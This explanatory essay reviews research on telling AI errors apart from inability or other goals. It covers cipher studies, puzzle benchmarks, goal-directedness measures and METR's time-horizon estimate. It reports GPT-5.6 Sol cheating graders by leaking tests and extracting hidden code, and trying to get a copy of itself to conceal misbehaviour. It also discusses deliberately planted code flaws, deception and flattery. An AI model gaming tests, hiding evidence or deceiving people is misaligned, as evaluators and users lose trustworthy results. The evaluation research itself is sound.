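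Low consistency between runs doesn't rule out a harmful goal. A model might deliberately plant a flaw in one program out of ten, choosing at random so that reviewers won't notice a pattern. Variance would account for 90% of its error, the same share as for a model that makes innocent mistakes at the same rate. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator would have to check whether the flaws keep giving the same outsider access.

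## Whether an AI system failed, could not do the task, or pursued another goal

Suppose a language model summarizes a long contract and leaves out the penalty clause. It may have missed the clause by chance. The contract may have been longer than the model can handle. Or its training may have favoured upbeat summaries, so it left out the clause because it was bad news.

All three summaries get the same low score, but an evaluator can try to find out what went wrong. If the model missed the clause by chance, a second attempt will probably include it. If the contract was too long, splitting it into parts should help. If the model also leaves bad news out of one-page contracts but includes good news of the same length, its training is the more likely cause.

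### Training goals and test scores

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi claim that language models look irrational because researchers judge them by something other than their training goals. This claim is easiest to test where a training goal predicts particular errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made such predictions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. Both models are now outdated, but the experiment is still a clear test of the claim.

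Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues expected such a model to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this with the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The same simple procedure decodes every message, so someone who has mastered it should do about equally well on all of them, but GPT-4 did better on some messages than on others.

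| Task | Easier version | GPT-4's accuracy | Harder version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Put a list of words in reverse order | The answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The common form of Pig Latin | 42% | A rare form | 23% |

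In one case, the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was written in a cipher that rarely appears online, and GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a decoded sentence depends on how well it fits the code and how common such a sentence is. Suppose a model's imperfect reading of the letters favours the right sentence over a rival by nine to one. If the right sentence is five times as common as the rival, the combined odds are 45 to 1 in its favour. If it is one-twentieth as common, the odds are 9 to 20, and the model picks the rival. A model that read the letters perfectly would rule out the rival however common it was.

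This counts against applying Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's claim here. When a text gives a coded message followed by its solution, the solution is usually correct, so a perfect next-word predictor would decode the message correctly. GPT-4 therefore did badly by the standards of both its training and the test. Leaning towards common sentences may have been sensible given its imperfect reading of the letters, but GPT-4 was not succeeding at a different task.

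The claim that an AI system pursued another goal is more convincing when that goal and the evaluator's standard call for different answers. If most websites misquote a famous line, a model that predicts web text well will misquote it too, and a test of accuracy will mark it wrong.

Even then, an evaluator can't assume that the training objective is the system's goal. Training changes a model's weights so that its outputs score better, but it need not give the model the goal of scoring well. McCoy and colleagues' comparison with biology illustrates the difference. The basic mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why people get back pain, but people with back pain aren't trying to walk on four legs. Likewise, next-word training can explain a model's errors even if predicting words isn't the model's goal when someone asks it to decode a message.

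Many models also go through a second stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, so an evaluator has more than one training objective to choose from. McCoy and colleagues left the second stage out of their analysis because they expected the much longer first stage to matter more.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, also tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason through problems before answering. It did much better than the older models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, on problems with unlikely answers.

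*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. R1 decoded a message correctly but failed to encode one, although its intermediate steps were right. A correctly encoded message looks like gibberish, so a tendency to produce likely text would make encoding harder. The models tested in *CipherBank* (2025) often got names wrong in two of the ciphers, which fits this explanation because names are hard to guess from context. Ordinary slips in a long calculation could also have caused these errors. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results help explain their errors but don't show what current models can decode.

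### The Illusion of Thinking

In June, Apple researchers started a dispute about the limits of reasoning models with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave several models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

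To move N disks, the player has to move the top N − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves.

The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers" to generalizable reasoning.

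Critics replied that the experiment did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. The models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits within 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
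| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

No model could have given a full answer for 13 disks or more. If a model also wrote out the whole list once while thinking, as the instructions asked, even 12 disks would take about 82,000 tokens.

Another puzzle, River Crossing, was sometimes impossible. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but the evaluators had counted these cases as failures by the models.

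Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Asking for a program avoids the output limit without making the puzzle smaller, which helps to distinguish whether a model knows the method from whether it can carry it out.

These criticisms were right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs in a revised version. But the criticisms don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. A full Tower of Hanoi answer for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the limit. River Crossing with three pairs has a solution of only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce a valid sequence only up to the fourth move.

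Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short because they misjudged how much they could write. In one replication, a model gave the pattern and then wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But an answer cut short should still be correct up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight-disk puzzles the models typically made an illegal or wrong move after about 40 of the 255 required moves.

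Longer answers also give a model more chances to slip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles almost perfectly. Suppose that it solved 95% of them and was equally likely to slip at every move. Its expected success rate on eight disks would be:

0.95<sup>255/31</sup> = 0.66

Nearly all the solutions the model tried for eight or more disks were wrong, so a constant rate of slips can't explain the collapse. Slips may become more common, though, as a model has more earlier moves to keep track of.

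Two other findings suggest that these models had trouble carrying out the procedure. Giving them the algorithm didn't help on either the Tower of Hanoi or a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. And as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' performance collapsed, the models spent fewer tokens on thinking, even though they had plenty left.

The drop in thinking, which looks like a lack of effort, might be resource-rational if more thinking would hardly have improved the chance of success. This would explain why the models gave up, but not why they couldn't solve the puzzles. An evaluator could test the explanation by making a model check each move against the rules before continuing. If the model then solved the eight-disk puzzle, it had the ability but hadn't been using it.

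The evidence fits a limit on how reliably the models of early 2025 could carry out a long procedure in text. It is weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier to reasoning, partly because the experimenters didn't let the models run code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that running code would hide the ability they wanted to measure. That is a fair reply if the question is what a model can do unaided, but people who give a model work to do don't usually stop it from using tools.

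Newer models make it harder to argue that models face a general limit of a few hundred steps. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated by the strictest of its three counts that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half of software tasks that take people 11 hours. Such tasks require many correct steps, but a model can run programs and fix its mistakes along the way. So the estimate doesn't show how many disks GPT-5.6 Sol could move by writing out every step.

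### Comparing performance with ability

To find out whether a model is using the abilities it has, an evaluator needs a separate measure of those abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test the parts of a task separately and work out how well the model should do on the whole. Goal-directedness, the degree to which a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal, is then:

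GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Each quantity is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the evaluator had underestimated the model's abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. For a 9-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.9 centimetres, while the average of nine is off by only about 0.3. Everitt and colleagues estimate full ability as follows:

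1. They ask the model to do nothing but estimate the height of a block, and record its errors.
2. They take the real heights from a tower-building problem and add errors drawn at random from that record.
3. They pick the two blocks that look tallest and note the real height of the tower they make.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

A tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres high on average. If a model's estimates of single blocks suggest that it should build a 17-centimetre tower, but its tower reaches only 16.2 centimetres, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6.

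Everitt and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025, and most fell short of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

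A model's goal-directedness score can differ a lot from its ordinary performance. In a task that required planning and then building two towers of similar height, no model performed perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were highly goal-directed, however, because their results were close to what their abilities predicted. GPT-4o was excellent at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

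Everitt and colleagues found that the extra text in a longer task didn't explain the drop in measuring. They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The improvement suggests that the model already had the skill to do better, though encouragement didn't close the whole gap.

A low score doesn't show that a model was careless. The model may have been unable to combine its skills, or it may have been pursuing another goal. On some tasks, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that balanced accuracy against brevity would look poorly motivated.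 If brevity is the reason, the model should measure more often when each measurement adds less text.

### Irrationality as lost utility

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, also compare what a model achieves with what it might have achieved. They argue that a model can learn the right values in training and still fail to act on them when it answers a question. They call the loss *rational value risk*:

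R = E[U(rational answer)] − E[U(actual answer)]

U is the utility of an answer, and E is the average over questions and attempts. On questions with a known solution, a right answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong answer has a utility of 0. In conversations, a judge compares the model's answer with one that people preferred, and the utility is 1 if the model wins, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses.

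Qian and He report losses across models and tests. Training that aligned models with the target values reduced the loss but didn't remove it. Combining several answers to the same question also helped, as one would expect if some errors varied from run to run. Longer reasoning helped too, but the gains shrank as the reasoning got longer.

The results are convincing evidence that models often give worse answers than the best available, but whether this is irrationality depends on how the "rational answer" is defined. Qian and He define it as the answer the model would give with the best possible setting of its weights. This resembles bounded optimality, which judges an agent against the best program its own machine could run. The experiments use a more demanding standard. For questions with known solutions, they give the rational answer a utility of 1, so the loss is the share of wrong answers.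 A model that can't do advanced mathematics then counts as irrational whenever it gets a hard problem wrong.

Suppose two models each solve 60% of a set of problems, and random answers solve none. Based on tests of the skills involved, the first model should solve 60% and the second 90%.

| Model | Solves | Should solve, given its skills | Goal-directedness | Rational value risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
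| First | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.4 |

Only Everitt and colleagues' measure distinguishes a model that lacks a skill from one that doesn't use it.

For conversations, Qian and He treat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers as rational. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the smallest models they tested. Their results on UltraFeedback, a set of conversations, show that the measured loss also depends on who judges the answers.

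| Model | Loss when the model judges the answers itself | Loss when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.034 | 0.208 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.068 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.119 | 0.221 |

Qwen2.5 7B gives nearly the best answers it could by its own judgement, but falls well short by the outside judge's. It may have different values from the outside judge, or it may be bad at recognizing better answers. This makes it hard to separate values from errors in these conversations, which is the purpose of the measure.

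### Three scores for one set of answers

In the examples so far, the evaluator knew which answers were successes. METR did not when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

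METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, each counting the cheating differently. Each way makes sense under a different assumption about what the model was trying to do.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | An assumption that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model was trying to do the task as intended, and cheated because it couldn't |
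| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model was pursuing something else, so these attempts don't show whether it could do the task |
| As success | Over 270 hours | none given | The model's goal was to pass, and that is the right goal to judge it by |

How an evaluator counts cheating can change the estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 20 hours each. It solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 out of 5 if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 8 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. The first rate is below 50%, so it puts the time horizon below 20 hours, while the other two put it above 20 hours.

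Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits a customer who wants working software rather than a passing grade. But it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have done the work honestly and cheated because it was quicker. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated avoids assuming that it couldn't do those tasks, but can overestimate its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. It also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the grader, which is a real and worrying ability but a different one from writing software.

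METR considers none of the three figures robust. One reason is that the suite has few long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded it in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people an estimated eight hours or more. The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. Another reason is that METR can reclassify only the cheating it detects, so any it missed counts as success under all three methods.

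METR judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems, based on the model's results on other tests and the long-term trend. This makes the highest figure hard to believe, but it doesn't show which of the other two is more accurate. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

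METR could close the loopholes and run the same tasks again to learn whether the model could have solved them honestly. METR thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation when a model hides the evidence, as in internal incidents OpenAI described to METR, where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal its misbehaviour.

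Evaluators can at least see such behaviour. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then have to ask what goal a model was pursuing even when it scored well.

### Rational action on a wrong model of the world

A system can also cause harm because its picture of the world is wrong. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that this explains why some models keep flattering users, inventing facts or deceiving people despite training against it. They use an idea from economics called Berk-Nash rationalizability, which describes an agent that chooses well given its beliefs but can't represent the world as it is. In outline:

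1. The agent acts and sees what happens.
2. Among the descriptions of the world that it can represent, it adopts the one that best fits what it has seen.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that description.
4. If the results of this action lead it back to the same description, the behaviour can continue indefinitely.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The best fit is the description with the smallest divergence from the truth. The agent's model is misspecified if even the best fit has a divergence above zero.

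Suppose an AI sales agent earns 1 point for each exaggeration that customers miss, loses 10 for each one they catch, and earns nothing for telling the truth. Customers catch 30% of exaggerations, but the agent can represent only two catch rates, 1% and 5%.

| Chance of getting caught | Divergence from the true 30% | Expected points from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.45 |
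| 30% (the truth) | 0 | −2.3 |

The agent settles on an estimate that it gets caught 5% of the time, however many customers catch it, because 5% is the closest it can get to the true rate. It therefore expects to gain 0.45 points by exaggerating, when it actually loses 2.3. An agent that could represent the true rate would learn to stop exaggerating.

Flattery can arise in a similar way. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that correct them, although the corrections are more often right. An agent that can't distinguish approval from accuracy will conclude that agreeing is more accurate. Like the buyer who sorted the chance of a faulty car into three categories, the agent misses a difference that matters to its task.

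Xu and colleagues say that such behaviours "are not errors" but rational responses to a flawed model. The sales agent does choose correctly given its beliefs, but its belief about customers is an error that makes it lose points.

The agent can also be rational without being safe. If a customer buys the wrong product because the agent exaggerated, the agent's good reasoning doesn't help the customer. Consistent exaggeration can do more harm than random exaggeration, because it misleads every customer who doesn't catch it instead of only some of them. An agent with accurate beliefs and a harmful goal could be perfectly rational and even more dangerous.

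Knowing that the fault lies in the agent's beliefs helps developers fix it. An agent that knew the true rate would stop exaggerating once the penalty for getting caught exceeded about 2.3 points. This agent would stop only when the penalty exceeded 19, so a modest penalty would have no effect. Xu and colleagues also claim that deception can persist whatever the objective risks, depending on which beliefs the agent can hold. They recommend that developers shape those beliefs as well as adjust rewards.

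They tested their theory on six families of models, including small versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, and report that safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of rewards, as they had predicted. This supports the theory as a description of behaviour but is weaker evidence about what the models believe, since different combinations of goals and errors can produce the same actions. A sales agent that knew the true rate but cared only about closing sales would exaggerate just as often. To test whether a false belief or the agent's goal explains the exaggeration, an evaluator could retrain the agent so that it can represent a 30% chance of getting caught. It should then stop exaggerating if the false belief was the cause, but will continue if it only wants to close sales.

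Xu and colleagues would call a system safe only if no beliefs it might settle on would justify an unacceptable action. Under this standard, harmful behaviour rightly counts as unsafe even when it is rational. But to apply it, an evaluator would have to know every belief the system could come to hold, which is much more than a test score can show.
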